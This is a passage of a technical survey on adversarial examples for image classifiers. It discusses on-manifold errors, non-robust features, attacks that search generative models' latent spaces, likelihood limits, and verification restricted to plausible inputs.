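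If this explanation is right, more robust networks should have class regions that have fewer dimensions and lie further from an arbitrary image. Salvatore and colleagues tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%. As robust accuracy rose, the number of dimensions fell, reaching around 250 for the most robust networks. The squared distance from a random noise image to the class region rose from near zero for the regions with the most dimensions to about 600 for those with the fewest. ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

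They also examined CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. The regions for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of meaningless letters each had more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions.

The dimension figures are indirect. A network's confidence varies continuously with the input, so a small enough step in any direction from an input above 90% confidence stays above 90%. Strictly speaking, the region therefore has all 3,072 dimensions in every network, robust or not. The variance measure instead shows how evenly a sample from the region spreads across directions. The nearest-neighbour measure was still rising at a million samples, so it gives only a lower bound.

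The sampling method also affects the measured dimension. Each sample starts as random noise, and a search changes it until the network's confidence passes 90%. For an undefended network, very little change is needed, so the samples keep most of the noise's variation. Unaltered noise would have a measured dimension close to 3,072. The measured dimension therefore partly reflects how far the search had to move, and the two predictions are not independent tests. Adversarial training could also change both robustness and dimension without one causing the other. Regardless of these measures, both noise images and photographs lie close to inputs that an undefended network confidently assigns to another class.

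### Errors on the manifold

Some adversarial examples lie on the data manifold. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) showed this with an artificial task in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. Each input is a point on one of two concentric spheres in 500-dimensional space, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere the point is on. The spheres are the data manifold, so the attacker can stay on it by rescaling the point to its original norm after every PGD step.

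A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. The attack still found errors on the inner sphere, at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues also proved that a low error rate can force errors to be close to most inputs. Suppose a classifier gets a fixed share of the inner sphere wrong. Its errors are furthest away on average if they form a single cap around one pole. But in high dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, so even a small cap has to extend almost that far. In 500 dimensions, a cap that covers 1% of the sphere begins only about 0.10 above the equator. For a classifier with accuracy p in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error can be at most about

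Φ⁻¹(p)/√n

up to a constant factor. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a Gaussian distribution falls. The bound applies to every classifier, whatever its architecture or training.

The spheres are a counterexample to the claim that adversarial examples always lie off the manifold. They are a poor model of photographs, though, because each sphere has 499 dimensions in a 500-dimensional space, while the images of one CIFAR-10 class appear to have only about 20. When Gilmer and colleagues trained the same network on spheres in fewer than 100 dimensions, their attack eventually stopped finding errors.

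Gilmer and colleagues doubted that the bound explains errors on real images. For MNIST, they constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contains 1% of the digits but whose average l_2 distance from a digit is 6.59. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors only 1.3 away on average. The shape of the MNIST data therefore doesn't force errors to be as close as they are in practice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also concludes that this geometry alone is unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples.

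*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) presents a method that gives a classifier with almost no errors even on the spheres, with or without an attack, given only a modest amount of training data. The method relies on the distances between data points, and uses the fact that two random points on a high-dimensional sphere of radius r are almost always about r√2 apart. This result is consistent with the bound, which limits only classifiers that misclassify some share of the sphere.

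Stutz and colleagues found on-manifold errors in images of letters, digits, clothing and faces by searching a generator's latent space (described in the next section). These errors were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. Errors therefore exist both on and off the manifold, but an attack that limits only pixel-space distance usually finds one off it.

### Patterns that occur in real images

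Another objection is that perturbations carry information that helps classify ordinary images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) chose a random class for each CIFAR-10 training image, perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and relabeled it as that class. To a person, the new labels looked wrong. Yet a new network trained only on these images classified 63.3% of the ordinary test images correctly. In a harder version, all the images of a class received the same wrong label, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still reached 43.7%, while guessing would give 10%.

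This could not happen in the two-dimensional example. The real data there never vary in x₂, so a classifier that learned from perturbations in x₂ would have learned nothing that applies to real data. Perturbations computed against real networks must therefore contain patterns that also distinguish real photographs of the classes. Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns non-robust features. With labels y of −1 and +1, a feature f is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average over the data. A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can make that average zero or negative with perturbations within the limit.

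A small change to the example adds such a feature. Let x₁ average +1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class, with a standard deviation of 1. Let x₂ average +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best classifier weights each coordinate by its average in the positive class divided by its variance. The weights are 1/1 = 1 and 0.1/0.01 = 10, so the classifier is again sign(x₁ + 10x₂). It is right 92% of the time, compared with 84% for a classifier that ignores x₂.

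From a typical positive input, (1, 0.1), the same classifier's answer changes after a step of only 0.20, again almost entirely in x₂. The step ends near (0.98, −0.10), where x₂ has a typical value for the negative class. The data density there is still 28% of its value at the start, so this time the perturbed input is plausible. People who can see only x₁ would call it positive, while someone who knew both distributions would consider the two labels equally likely. Ilyas and colleagues therefore regard adversarial examples as a human phenomenon, in that people count these answers as errors because they do not use the same patterns as the classifier.

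For photographs, the two explanations are compatible. A perturbed image may combine the visible shape of a dog with faint patterns from photographs of cats, and this combination may not occur in real images even though each part does. The relabelling experiment shows that perturbations contain some useful patterns, but it doesn't show that the perturbed images are plausible. PixelCNN's low likelihoods suggest that they are implausible.

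Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tried to separate perturbations that use such patterns from those that exploit a weakness specific to one network, which they call adversarial bugs. For each network they attacked, they trained four more in the same way from different random starting weights, and compared the four networks' average output on the original and attacked images. A large difference suggests that the perturbation changed a pattern that all the networks had learned from the data, while a perturbation that barely changes the average output counts as a bug.

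On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, many of the successful attacks at the smallest limits were bugs, while larger perturbations mostly used patterns shared with other networks. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, ordinary PGD images made at a limit of 16/255 kept the attacker's chosen label in 95% of cases, while images deliberately made not to fool the other networks returned to their original label in 86%.

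Agreement between networks is imperfect evidence that a pattern is present in real images, because networks with the same architecture and training data may also make the same mistakes off the manifold. Song and colleagues argued that one adversarial image often fools several networks because they all lack training in the same region. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that the patterns are useful in general, arguing that if they were as useful as natural features, a model should be able to learn good representations of images from them alone. Ilyas and colleagues also acknowledge that adversarial examples can have other causes, citing some constructed by Preetum Nakkiran from which a network can't learn to classify real images.

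### Perturbations of adversarially trained networks

Much of this evidence comes from undefended networks, where adversarial perturbations usually look like noise. The gradients of adversarially trained networks tend to look more like changes to an image's content. Ilyas and colleagues derive a similar effect for classes with Gaussian distributions, where adversarial training in effect makes the classifier treat every direction as more variable than it is. This matters most where the real variance is small. In the modified example, adding 0.1 to both variances makes the two weights equal. The distance from (1, 0.1) to the nearest point where the classifier's answer changes then grows from 0.20 to 0.78, and an attacker has to change x₁, the coordinate that people can see, as much as x₂.

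Tests on real networks partly support this. Crawford and colleagues found that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network resisted bugs at small limits, and that attacks did not mostly change shared patterns until the limit reached around 32/255, four times the usual 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues found that some attacks on a very robust network turned the image into a recognisable picture of another class at 8/255.

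Salvatore and colleagues also compared samples from the class regions of different networks. Samples from an undefended network have equal strength in fine and coarse detail, like white noise. In photographs, coarse detail is much stronger, and samples from more robust networks are closer to that pattern. Some samples from a network with a robust accuracy of 71.07% are recognisable as horses, dogs or deer, but none are from a network with 43.21%.

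These samples can have recognisable content and still be implausible. Salvatore and colleagues compared the main directions in which the samples vary with those in which natural images vary. Even for the most robust networks, the two sets matched only slightly better than chance.

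## Searching for perturbations in a generative model's latent space

A norm-bounded attack can change every pixel separately, and most combinations of these changes move the image away from the data manifold. The main remedy is to let the attacker change only a latent code, which a generator turns into the image that the classifier receives.

### The latent ball

Let G be a generator and E an encoder that turns an image x into a code for G. The attacker adds a change ζ to the code and solves

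maximise L(θ, G(E(x) + ζ), y) over ζ, subject to ‖ζ‖ ≤ η

The latent ball around the code of x is the set of images that G generates from all the permitted codes. The norm is usually l_2 or l_∞, as in pixel space, but it measures the change to the code, so the pixels can change by any amount.

For a small ζ, the generated image is approximately

G(z + ζ) ≈ G(z) + Jζ

where z = E(x) and J is the matrix of derivatives of the generator's output with respect to the code. If the code has 10 numbers and the image has 784 pixels, J has 10 columns, so all small changes lie in a space of at most 10 dimensions. For a generator that fits the data well, these are the directions along the manifold. In the two-dimensional example where all the data lie on the line x₂ = 0, a perfect generator is G(z) = (z, 0). The attacker cannot change x₂, so the classifier's weight of 10 on that coordinate does no harm.

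The latent ball also measures distance in different units. In the modified example, where x₂ varies only a tenth as much as x₁, a generator for the positive class is

G(z₁, z₂) = (1 + z₁, 0.1 + 0.1z₂)

In pixel space, a step of 0.20 from (1, 0.1) was enough to change the answer of sign(x₁ + 10x₂), and nearly all of it was in x₂. That step moves the latent code by almost 2, because a change of 0.2 in x₂ is two standard deviations. The shortest step in latent space that changes the answer is (−1, −1), which has length 1.41. It moves x₁ from 1 to 0, so people would see the change. The latent ball thus allows only small changes in directions where real inputs hardly vary, which are the directions PGD exploits.

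### The attack step by step

An evaluator who wants to attribute a failure to the search has to go through five steps:

1. Encode the image to obtain z = E(x).
2. Decode z without changing it, and check that the classifier still gives the reconstruction G(z) the label y.
3. Search for the ζ within the limit that raises the loss most. PGD works here too, with gradients that pass through both the classifier and the generator.
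4. Decode z + ζ and check that the classifier's answer is no longer y.
5. Check that the new image still belongs to class y.

Stutz and colleagues attacked images of letters, digits, clothing and faces in this way. They trained a separate VAE-GAN for each class, a VAE with a GAN's discriminator added to sharpen its images. Each code has 10 numbers, with a standard Gaussian prior. The attacker could change each number by up to η = 0.3 but had to keep it between −2 and 2. The search took up to 40 gradient steps from each of several random starting points and stopped as soon as the predicted label changed.

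If all ten numbers change by the full 0.3, the code moves 0.3 × √10 ≈ 0.95 in l_2. Two codes drawn at random from the prior are typically about √20 ≈ 4.5 apart, so the attacker can move about a fifth of the way to an unrelated image of the same class. The limits of −2 and 2 keep the search away from codes that were rare in the generator's training, but only about 63% of codes drawn from the full ten-dimensional prior satisfy them.

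The successful changes looked like edits to the content, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover. For FONTS, Stutz and colleagues used the program that draws the letters as a perfect generator and searched over its six numbers, so every result was an ordinary transformed letter. On EMNIST, 667 on-manifold adversarial examples were clearly closer to the approximated manifold than the images PGD produced in pixel space.

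The final label check should use the image as the classifier will receive it. In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested an older latent-space attack that stops at the classifier's decision boundary. Many of its images returned to their original class when saved with 8 bits per colour value.

### Reconstruction error

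The check in step 2 matters because an encoder and generator rarely reproduce an image exactly. Suppose the generator in the first two-dimensional example has a small constant error, so that G(z) = (z, −0.1). On its outputs the classifier returns sign(z − 1), so it misclassifies every reconstruction with z between 0 and 1 before the attacker has changed anything. The classifier makes no mistakes on real inputs, and these errors occur only because the generator's outputs lie off the manifold. An evaluator who skips the check would record them as successful on-manifold attacks.

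Stutz and colleagues count successes among test images that the classifier labels correctly, but they do not describe a separate check of the reconstructions. Because their search stops at the first wrong label, an image that the VAE-GAN reproduced badly could count as a success. This concern is greatest for their photographs of faces, where they acknowledge that the VAE-GANs approximate the manifold poorly and that most of the adversarial examples are not very realistic.

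A normalising flow avoids reconstruction error because it decodes each code to exactly the image it came from. In *Semantic Perturbations with Normalizing Flows for Improved Generalization*, Yüksel, Stich and colleagues (2021) used a flow to run the latent-ball attack on CIFAR-10, with an l_2 limit of 1 and three gradient steps. The attack reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from about 95% to 58.8%. Random changes of up to 0.25 in each number of the code left accuracy at 90.5%.

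Latent distance and pixel distance are only loosely related. The random changes, with a latent length of about 10, moved the images by 4.18 in pixel space on average. The adversarial changes, with a latent length of at most 1, moved them by 4.61, about nine times the usual l_2 limit. Per unit of latent distance, the search changed the image roughly eleven times as much as random noise did. A single η therefore permits very different amounts of visible change in different directions, and a search that follows gradients tends to find the directions in which the image changes most.

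Despite these large changes, the altered images were statistically closer to the training images than PGD's were. Yüksel and colleagues measured this with the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares the average and spread of the features that a trained network extracts from two sets of images. A lower FID means the sets are more similar. The latent attack scored 3.65, while PGD with a limit of 0.03 scored 23.61. However, FID describes a whole set, so a few implausible images barely affect it.

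Yüksel and colleagues suspect that inexact decoding also harms training. When they trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on adversarial images from VAE-GANs, its accuracy on unaltered images was 94.2%, compared with 95.2% for a standard classifier. A classifier trained on adversarial images from the flow reached 96.6%. But the VAE-GANs used settings chosen for photographs of faces, and the flow may be the better model of the data. They leave separating the two explanations to later work.

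The drawback of exact decoding is that a flow assigns a code to every possible image, including television static and every image that PGD could produce. A generator with a 10-number code rules out almost all of pixel space, but a flow rules out none of it, so only the limit η restricts the search. Yüksel and colleagues describe their search as on-manifold because the flow models the data, but invertibility alone does not justify that description.

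### Generators for a single class

Step 5 is the hardest to automate. By the definition of Stutz and colleagues, an on-manifold adversarial example x̃ keeps its label y if y is still the most probable label under the true data distribution:

p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other label y′

Nobody knows these probabilities for real images, so Stutz and colleagues rely on the generator instead. A generator trained only on fives should produce only fives, however far the attacker moves the code. The evaluator knows each test image's label, so they can choose the matching generator.

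Stutz and colleagues also tried one generator for all classes. In a shared latent space, a continuous path leads from the fives to the sixes, and the limit on ζ does not depend on where the classes meet. An attack that maximises the loss for the label "5" can therefore increase it by moving towards the sixes. They reduced η from 0.3 to 0.1 to prevent this, but some images still changed class. When they trained classifiers on such images with the original labels, accuracy on ordinary test images fell slightly below that of normal training, whereas training on images from class-specific generators had improved it on letters and digits.

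Separate generators can fail as well, even when each one is a perfect model of its class. They guarantee that x̃ could be an image of class y, but the definition requires y to be more probable than any other class. By Bayes' rule, p(y | x̃) is proportional to p(x̃ | y)p(y), so the label also depends on how often the other classes produce the same image. Suppose an image feature averages 0 in class A and 3 in class B, with a standard deviation of 1 in both, and the classes are equally common. An attacker starts from an image of class A with a value of 1.3 and moves the code by 0.3 to reach 1.6. The generator for class A can produce the new image, but the image has a 57% probability of belonging to class B.

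FONTS contains an example of this overlap. Its program rotates letters by up to 90 degrees in either direction, and an H on its side looks much like an I with serifs. The program still labels it H, so a classifier that predicts I is counted as wrong, although many people would make the same error.

An imperfect generator introduces its own errors. Some random samples from the VAE-GANs were malformed, and one adversarial example on FONTS was an irregular A that the true program could not have drawn. When a letter is malformed, it may be impossible to say whether the classifier was wrong. Training one generator per class also becomes laborious as the number of classes grows, since ImageNet would need 1,000. A single conditional generator, which takes the class as an extra input, is the practical alternative, but its images have the intended label only to the extent that the input controls what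 it generates.

### Other limits on the search

Attacks that use generative models differ in where they start, what they limit and why the label should survive:

| Search | Starting point | Limit | Reason to expect the same label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent ball | Code of a real image | Distance in latent space | Generator for one class, or a small η |
| Sampling near a code | Code of a real image | Closest successful code | Closeness in latent space |
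| Generation from scratch | Random code | Range of the generator | Class that the generator received |
| Range plus pixel limit | Pair of codes | Range of the generator and distance in pixel space | Closeness in pixel space |
| Learned perturbation set | Real image and a code for the change | Distance in latent space | Real pairs that show the same object |

Zhao, Dua and Singh introduced sampling near a code in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (2018). They used a GAN, which has no encoder, so they trained a separate network to estimate an image's code. The attack draws random codes around that estimate, widens the search until the classifier's prediction changes, and keeps the closest code that worked. It does not need the classifier's gradients, so it also works on classifiers that expose only their predictions. The gap between 90.5% and 58.8% in the experiment of Yüksel and colleagues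 suggests that random sampling misses many errors. The distance to the closest successful sample is therefore only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest error.

In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018), Song, Shu and colleagues searched a conditional GAN's latent space for images of a chosen class that the classifier gets wrong. They did not start from an original image, so there is no reconstruction error, but an evaluator also cannot say what share of the test images the classifier handles robustly. The correct label depends entirely on the GAN, which may have generated something other than the chosen class. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, count this among the attacks that do not restrict the attacker at all.

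Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues combined both kinds of limit in *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017). Their attack searches for two latent codes whose images are close together in pixel space but which the classifier labels differently. Using only generated images excludes noise that the generator cannot produce, and the pixel limit excludes large edits such as a new background. As with a norm ball alone, a short stroke can still turn one digit into another. The pixel limit also excludes the large but harmless changes that a latent ball allows.

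### Perturbation sets learned from real changes

All these attacks depend on whatever variation a generator happens to have learned. Wong and Kolter instead start from changes that someone has observed. They collect pairs (x, x̃), where x̃ is a changed version of x, such as the same scene under different lighting. A generator g then learns to produce the changed image from the original and a code z:

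S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}

The set S(x) is the threat model for x. The code z describes only the change to the image, so the generator does not have to rebuild the whole image from a few numbers, and Wong and Kolter report none of the usual blurriness of VAEs. An attack can run ordinary PGD on z. Both images in a pair show the same object, so they have the same label unless the change has made the object unrecognisable.

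They propose two criteria for judging such a set. The necessary subset criterion concerns coverage. For a real pair (x, x̃), the set must contain some x′ with

d(x′, x̃) ≤ δ

where d is a distance such as mean squared error. The sufficient likelihood criterion concerns how the set spreads its probability. If codes come from the prior, cut off at radius ε, then the real changed image must have an average probability density of at least a chosen value:

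E[p(x̃ | z, x)] ≥ δ

Wong and Kolter prove that a conditional VAE, whose encoder, prior and generator all also receive x, meets both criteria if it trains well enough. If a ball of radius r contains most of a standard Gaussian distribution, then as the training objective approaches its theoretical optimum, the ball contains a code that reproduces x̃ almost perfectly. They also bound the average error over all codes in the ball, but the bound includes a factor that grows exponentially with r and with the remaining gap between the encoder's codes and the prior. They note that real VAEs may not be able to reach the optimum.

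They therefore measured the errors on test images. One of their sets covers twelve corruptions of CIFAR-10 images, such as fog, blur and pixelation, at the highest severity. Another covers a thousand scenes photographed under 25 lighting conditions. The closest image in each set had an average error of 0.005 for corruptions and 0.006 for lighting. Random codes gave errors of 0.029 and 0.049. Larger errors are natural for random codes, since a code for fog should not reproduce a blurred image. If the errors are mean squared differences on a scale from 0 to 1, 0.005 corresponds to about 0.07 per colour value, more than twice the usual l_∞ limit of 8/255.

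Both criteria allow the set to contain images other than realistic perturbations. The set of all possible images satisfies the necessary subset criterion perfectly, and Wong and Kolter note that an l_p ball also has no approximation error. Sufficient likelihood does penalise a set that spreads its probability too widely, but it is an average, so it hardly changes if one code in a million produces nonsense. An attacker who searches for the highest loss may well find that code. The set also contains mixtures of corruptions that may be missing from the training data. For example, Wong and Kolter show images that change gradually from fog to blur to pixelation.

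Their choice of radius at least ties the limit to real changes. They encoded observed corruptions and took the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the codes' sizes, which gave radii of 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2. An η of 0.3 in the latent space of a VAE-GAN has no comparable interpretation. At a radius of 3.9, a network with ordinary training kept 17.8% accuracy, one trained against l_∞ perturbations kept 50.7%, and one trained on attacks within the learned set kept 66.1%. But evaluators can use the method only for changes that they can photograph or simulate, so they cannot use it to discover kinds of variation that nobody thought to collect.

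### Searching with diffusion models

VAE-GANs that worked adequately on letters and digits already performed poorly on small photographs of faces. Recent attacks on ImageNet classifiers therefore use large pretrained diffusion models, mostly versions of Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. Because Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, an attacker can search the codes of its autoencoder or the noisier versions of those codes that occur during generation.

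In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) search the autoencoder's codes without running diffusion. Their attack encodes an image, changes the code over 150 gradient steps to increase one classifier's loss, and decodes the result. Every 10 steps, it smooths the change to the code to remove fine artefacts. They then try the decoded image on other classifiers. The decoder turns most changes into broad, smooth patterns, and Shaar and colleagues suggest that different classifiers share a weakness to such patterns.

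They also wanted to keep each pixel within 16/255 of the original, but the decoder may not be able to produce an image whose pixels have been clipped to that range. They instead added a penalty for exceeding the limit, which discourages violations but doesn't prevent them. Their reported peak signal-to-noise ratios, a logarithmic measure of the average squared difference between two images, imply that violations were common. The typical difference per colour value was about 0.08 for the full attack, while 16/255 is only 0.063. Encoding and decoding an image without any attack already changed it by about 0.05 per value. Those plain reconstructions also counted as successful attacks 10.2% of the time, although the classifiers may have already got some of the original images wrong.

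Attacks on the noisier codes begin with inversion, which runs a deterministic sampler backwards from the image's code to a noisy code that the sampler would turn back into approximately the same image. The attacker changes this noisy code and runs the sampler forwards again. The remaining steps rework the change along with the rest of the picture, using what the network has learned from real images about how a picture should look at each stage.

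Inversion introduces another reconstruction error. Each backward step needs the noise estimate for a code that the program has not computed yet, so it uses the estimate for a neighbouring code, and the errors accumulate. Chen and colleagues compensate by adjusting one of the network's text inputs until the sampler reproduces the original. *IDATA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes the error from the diffusion steps, but not the autoencoder's own error, by processing two copies of the code together. Each copy's update uses a noise estimate computed from the other copy, so the program can undo every step exactly. It can also recompute intermediate results instead of storing them, which reduced the attack's memory use from 37.9 to 13.1 gigabytes.

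How far back the inversion goes determines what the attacker can change, because the sampler sets an image's overall layout early in generation and fills in the details later. Pan and colleagues invert 20 of 50 steps. When they inverted 24, the results exceeded their cap on perceptual distance, which compares images by the features a trained network extracts. Their attack penalises this distance and has no pixel limit. It changes only the low-frequency part of the noisy code, which carries an image's overall shapes. On average, images made to fool ResNet-50 fooled ten other networks 62.7% of the time, compared with an error rate of 10.6% on unaltered images.

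Chen and colleagues invert only the last 5 of 20 steps, and their attack needs no gradients from the classifier. At each stage, the attack tries small changes to the code, observes how the classifier's probabilities change, and keeps a change of at most 0.1 to each number in the code. With 720 queries per image, the best version reduced the average accuracy of eleven classifiers from 89.4% to 12.1%. The limit of 0.1 applies to each stage separately, so the changes can add up over the six stages, and a single latent ball around the original code does not describe what the attack allows.

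The attacker can also manipulate the text input, but this may make the original label wrong. In one variant, Chen and colleagues also steer the sampler towards the class that the classifier currently ranks second. This lowered the average accuracy to 6.1%, but they warn that strong steering can add features of that class to the image. If a photograph of a dog gains enough features of a cat, the classifier may be right to label it a cat. Their alternative, which searches for a slightly different version of the original class's text input, changed image quality much less.

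### The size of the latent space

Stable Diffusion's autoencoder reduces each side of an image by a factor of eight and stores four numbers for each remaining position. A 512 × 512 image therefore has a code of 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers, 48 times fewer than its 786,432 colour values but more than five times as many as a CIFAR-10 image has in pixel space. Salvatore and colleagues estimated that the natural images of one ImageNet class have only about 20 dimensions.

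The counting argument against norm balls therefore also applies in this latent space. If 20 of 16,384 directions follow the manifold, the component of a random step along the manifold is about 3.5% as long as the whole step, compared with 8% for a CIFAR-10 image in pixel space. Pan and colleagues' low-frequency restriction keeps a quarter of the numbers, which would still leave 4,096 for an image of this size.

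The design of latent diffusion models also shows that most codes do not correspond to photographs. If they did, decoding random codes would produce photographs, and the diffusion model would be unnecessary. The autoencoder learns to compress and restore images, which is much easier than producing only plausible ones.

Shaar and colleagues' experiments show that a search can move far from natural images even when every result is an output of the decoder. When they changed the codes without smoothing or a pixel penalty, the attack succeeded 96.8% of the time, but the FID of the results was 122, compared with 35 for plain reconstructions. Smoothing the changes lowered the FID to 85 and the success rate to 82.0%, so part of the attack's strength came from images that were further from natural ones.

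Changing the noisy codes seems to help. On a similar set of ImageNet photographs, the attack of Chen and colleagues had an FID of 59.6 without steering, close to the 57.8 of unaltered images. Small changes at each stage and the sampler's later steps may both contribute, and the experiment does not separate them. But the sampler does not reduce the number of dimensions, since an invertible deterministic sampler produces a different output for every noisy code. Chen and colleagues also make their last change after the final sampling step, so no later step can correct it. If an attacker can reach nearly every code, the attack needs a further restriction to probable codes, such as a limit on likelihood.

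## Limiting the search by likelihood

An attacker who changes a latent code can push it into regions where the generator had little or no training. To prevent this, an evaluator can limit the search to codes whose probability density under the prior exceeds a chosen threshold. These codes form a density level set.

### Two different balls

For a standard Gaussian prior over n numbers, the log-density of a code z is

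log p(z) = −½‖z‖² − (n/2) log 2π

Under a standard Gaussian prior, the density of a latent code depends only on its distance from the origin, so the codes above any density threshold form a ball around the origin. Limiting the size of a latent perturbation instead gives a ball around the code of a real image.

A limit on density and a limit on distance from the original code each allow codes that the other is meant to exclude. When a code has ten numbers, the ball around the origin that holds 99% of random codes has a radius of 4.8. Two codes inside it can be 9.6 apart, about twice the typical distance between unrelated codes, so the density limit does not keep an image similar to its original. It can preserve the label only if each class has its own generator. Stutz and colleagues limit distance by letting a code move at most 0.95. A code of length 4.5 can then reach a length of 5.45, where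 the density is about 25 times lower than at the edge of the 99% ball. An evaluator who wants plausible variations of one particular image needs both limits.

The squared length of a random code follows a chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom, and the square root of its 99% quantile is the radius of the 99% ball:

| Numbers in the code | Radius holding 99% of codes | Share of codes with every number between −2 and 2 | Distance from the origin to (2, …, 2) |
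|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.8 | 63% | 6.3 |
| 100 | 11.7 | 0.95% | 20 |
| 512 | 24.3 | about 4 in 10¹¹ | 45.3 |
| 3,072 | 57.1 | about 7 in 10⁶³ | 110.9 |

The last two columns describe the limit that Stutz and colleagues used, which keeps each number between −2 and 2. This box is a poor substitute for a density limit even with ten numbers. It excludes the code (3, 0, …, 0), which has length 3, but includes the corner (2, …, 2), whose density is about five million times lower. With 512 numbers, a random code has on average 23 numbers outside the range, so the box excludes practically everything the generator was trained on. To hold 99% of codes, it would have to extend to about ±4.3. (High density has a problem of its own in so many dimensions, because the densest codes are not typical ones. The next section deals with that.)

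### From latent density to pixel density

A limit on the density of codes is not automatically a limit on the density of images, because the generator stretches some parts of latent space more than others. For an invertible generator G, the change-of-variables formula gives

log p(x) = log p(z) − log |det J(z)|

where x = G(z) and J(z) is the matrix of derivatives of G at z. The sign is the reverse of the earlier formula for flows because J here belongs to the map from code to image. An image therefore has a density above t exactly when

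log p(z) > log t + log |det J(z)|

If the determinant is the same everywhere, the right-hand side is constant, and the density level sets in pixel space are the images of balls around the origin. If the determinant varies, the threshold depends on the code.

Suppose a generator of single numbers returns z when z is negative and 10z when it is positive. The code 0.5 has a density of 0.352, and the generator turns it into the input 5, which has a density of 0.035. The code −2 has a density of 0.054, and the generator leaves it unchanged, so the input −2 has the same density. A limit of |z| < 1 would therefore admit the input 5 and exclude the input −2, even though −2 is more likely.

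Codes from the 99% ball always account for 99% of what the generator produces, however much it stretches the latent space. But if its Jacobian is uneven, these are not the 99% of outputs with the highest pixel density. Many generators have no pixel density to limit. If a code has 10 numbers and an image has 784 pixels, the outputs occupy zero volume in pixel space unless the model adds pixel noise, as a VAE does.

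### Testing with random codes

The simplest way to use the prior is to draw codes from it. Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, join a classifier f to a separate generator G_c for each class c. They call the classifier δ-correct if, for every class,

P(f(G_c(z)) = c) ≥ 1 − δ

where z is a random code. Their stricter property, (ε, δ)-robustness, requires that

P(f(G_c(z′)) = c for all z′ with ‖z′ − z‖ ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

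This definition uses the prior to choose the centres and a latent ball to limit the changes. They estimate that 10,000 random codes are enough to measure either probability to within about one percentage point.

They tested eight digit classifiers, each with over 99% accuracy on the MNIST test images. On digits from GANs trained on ordinary MNIST, accuracy ranged from 97.8% to 99.6%. On digits from GANs whose training images also included rotated, sheared and shifted copies, it ranged from 92.8% to 97.7%. The score thus depends heavily on the kind of images the generator was trained on, but much less on the particular images, since two GANs trained on separate halves of a larger digit collection gave nearly the same results. Some of the errors may also come from the generator rather than the classifiers. When five people looked at 100 generated digits, they correctly identified 96, and the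 other four were unreadable or looked like a different digit.

Fijalkow and Gupta could measure correctness this way but not robustness, because every sampled code needs a separate proof that its latent ball contains no errors. Each proof took from dozens of seconds to a few minutes. At a minute each, 10,000 proofs would take about a week for a single classifier. Fijalkow and Gupta instead searched for failures by following the gradient from a random code for an 8 until the classifier's output changed, and found examples in less than a minute.

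### Proofs restricted to plausible inputs

Verifiers commonly handle infinitely many inputs at once in one of two ways. Deductive verifiers translate the network into a logical formula. A ReLU neuron, for example, returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so two linear conditions describe it. A solver then searches for an input that satisfies the stated conditions but makes the network violate the required property. It either returns such a counterexample or proves that none exists. Abstract interpretation instead takes a simple shape containing all the permitted inputs and passes it through the network layer by layer, enlarging it where necessary so that it never loses a possible output. If the final shape contains only acceptable outputs, the property holds. If it doesn't, the unacceptable outputs may come only from the enlargement, and the method doesn't provide a counterexample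 to check.

Without a restriction on the inputs, the solver usually returns noise. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, restrict it with an autoencoder trained on the data. Autoencoders tend to restore unfamiliar images badly, so the condition for an input x is

‖x − g(x)‖_∞ ≤ ε

where g(x) is the restored image. The property they checked was that whenever the classifier returns a given class, its confidence exceeds a threshold. They tried ten values of ε and twenty thresholds on small networks for 14 × 14 digits and 16 × 16 traffic signs, and the verifier found a counterexample in all 2,000 runs. The counterexamples they show for digits look like digits. When they dropped the autoencoder condition, they could not find a single counterexample that resembled the original data.

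The condition is fairly loose. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even the smallest ε they used, 0.05, is larger than the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 (about 0.03), so an image can differ from its restored version by noise of that size and still pass. The autoencoder also gives no probability, so we cannot tell what share of real digits a given ε admits.

Other researchers have used generative models for the same purpose. According to *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), Toledo and colleagues introduced the first method for distribution-based falsification and verification, which uses a model of the network's environment to focus both the search for errors and the proof on meaningful inputs. The survey also describes testing methods that discard generated images if a VAE assigns them a low density. These methods find more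 meaningful faults, but finding no faults does not guarantee that there are none.

A developer can also join the generator to the classifier and verify them as one network that takes the latent code as input. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) does this and points out that most verifiers accept only networks made of linear pieces, whereas generators usually end in a sigmoid or tanh function to keep pixel values in range. The few verifiers that handle these S-shaped functions approximate them more loosely, so they may fail to prove a property that is true.

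### VeriFlow

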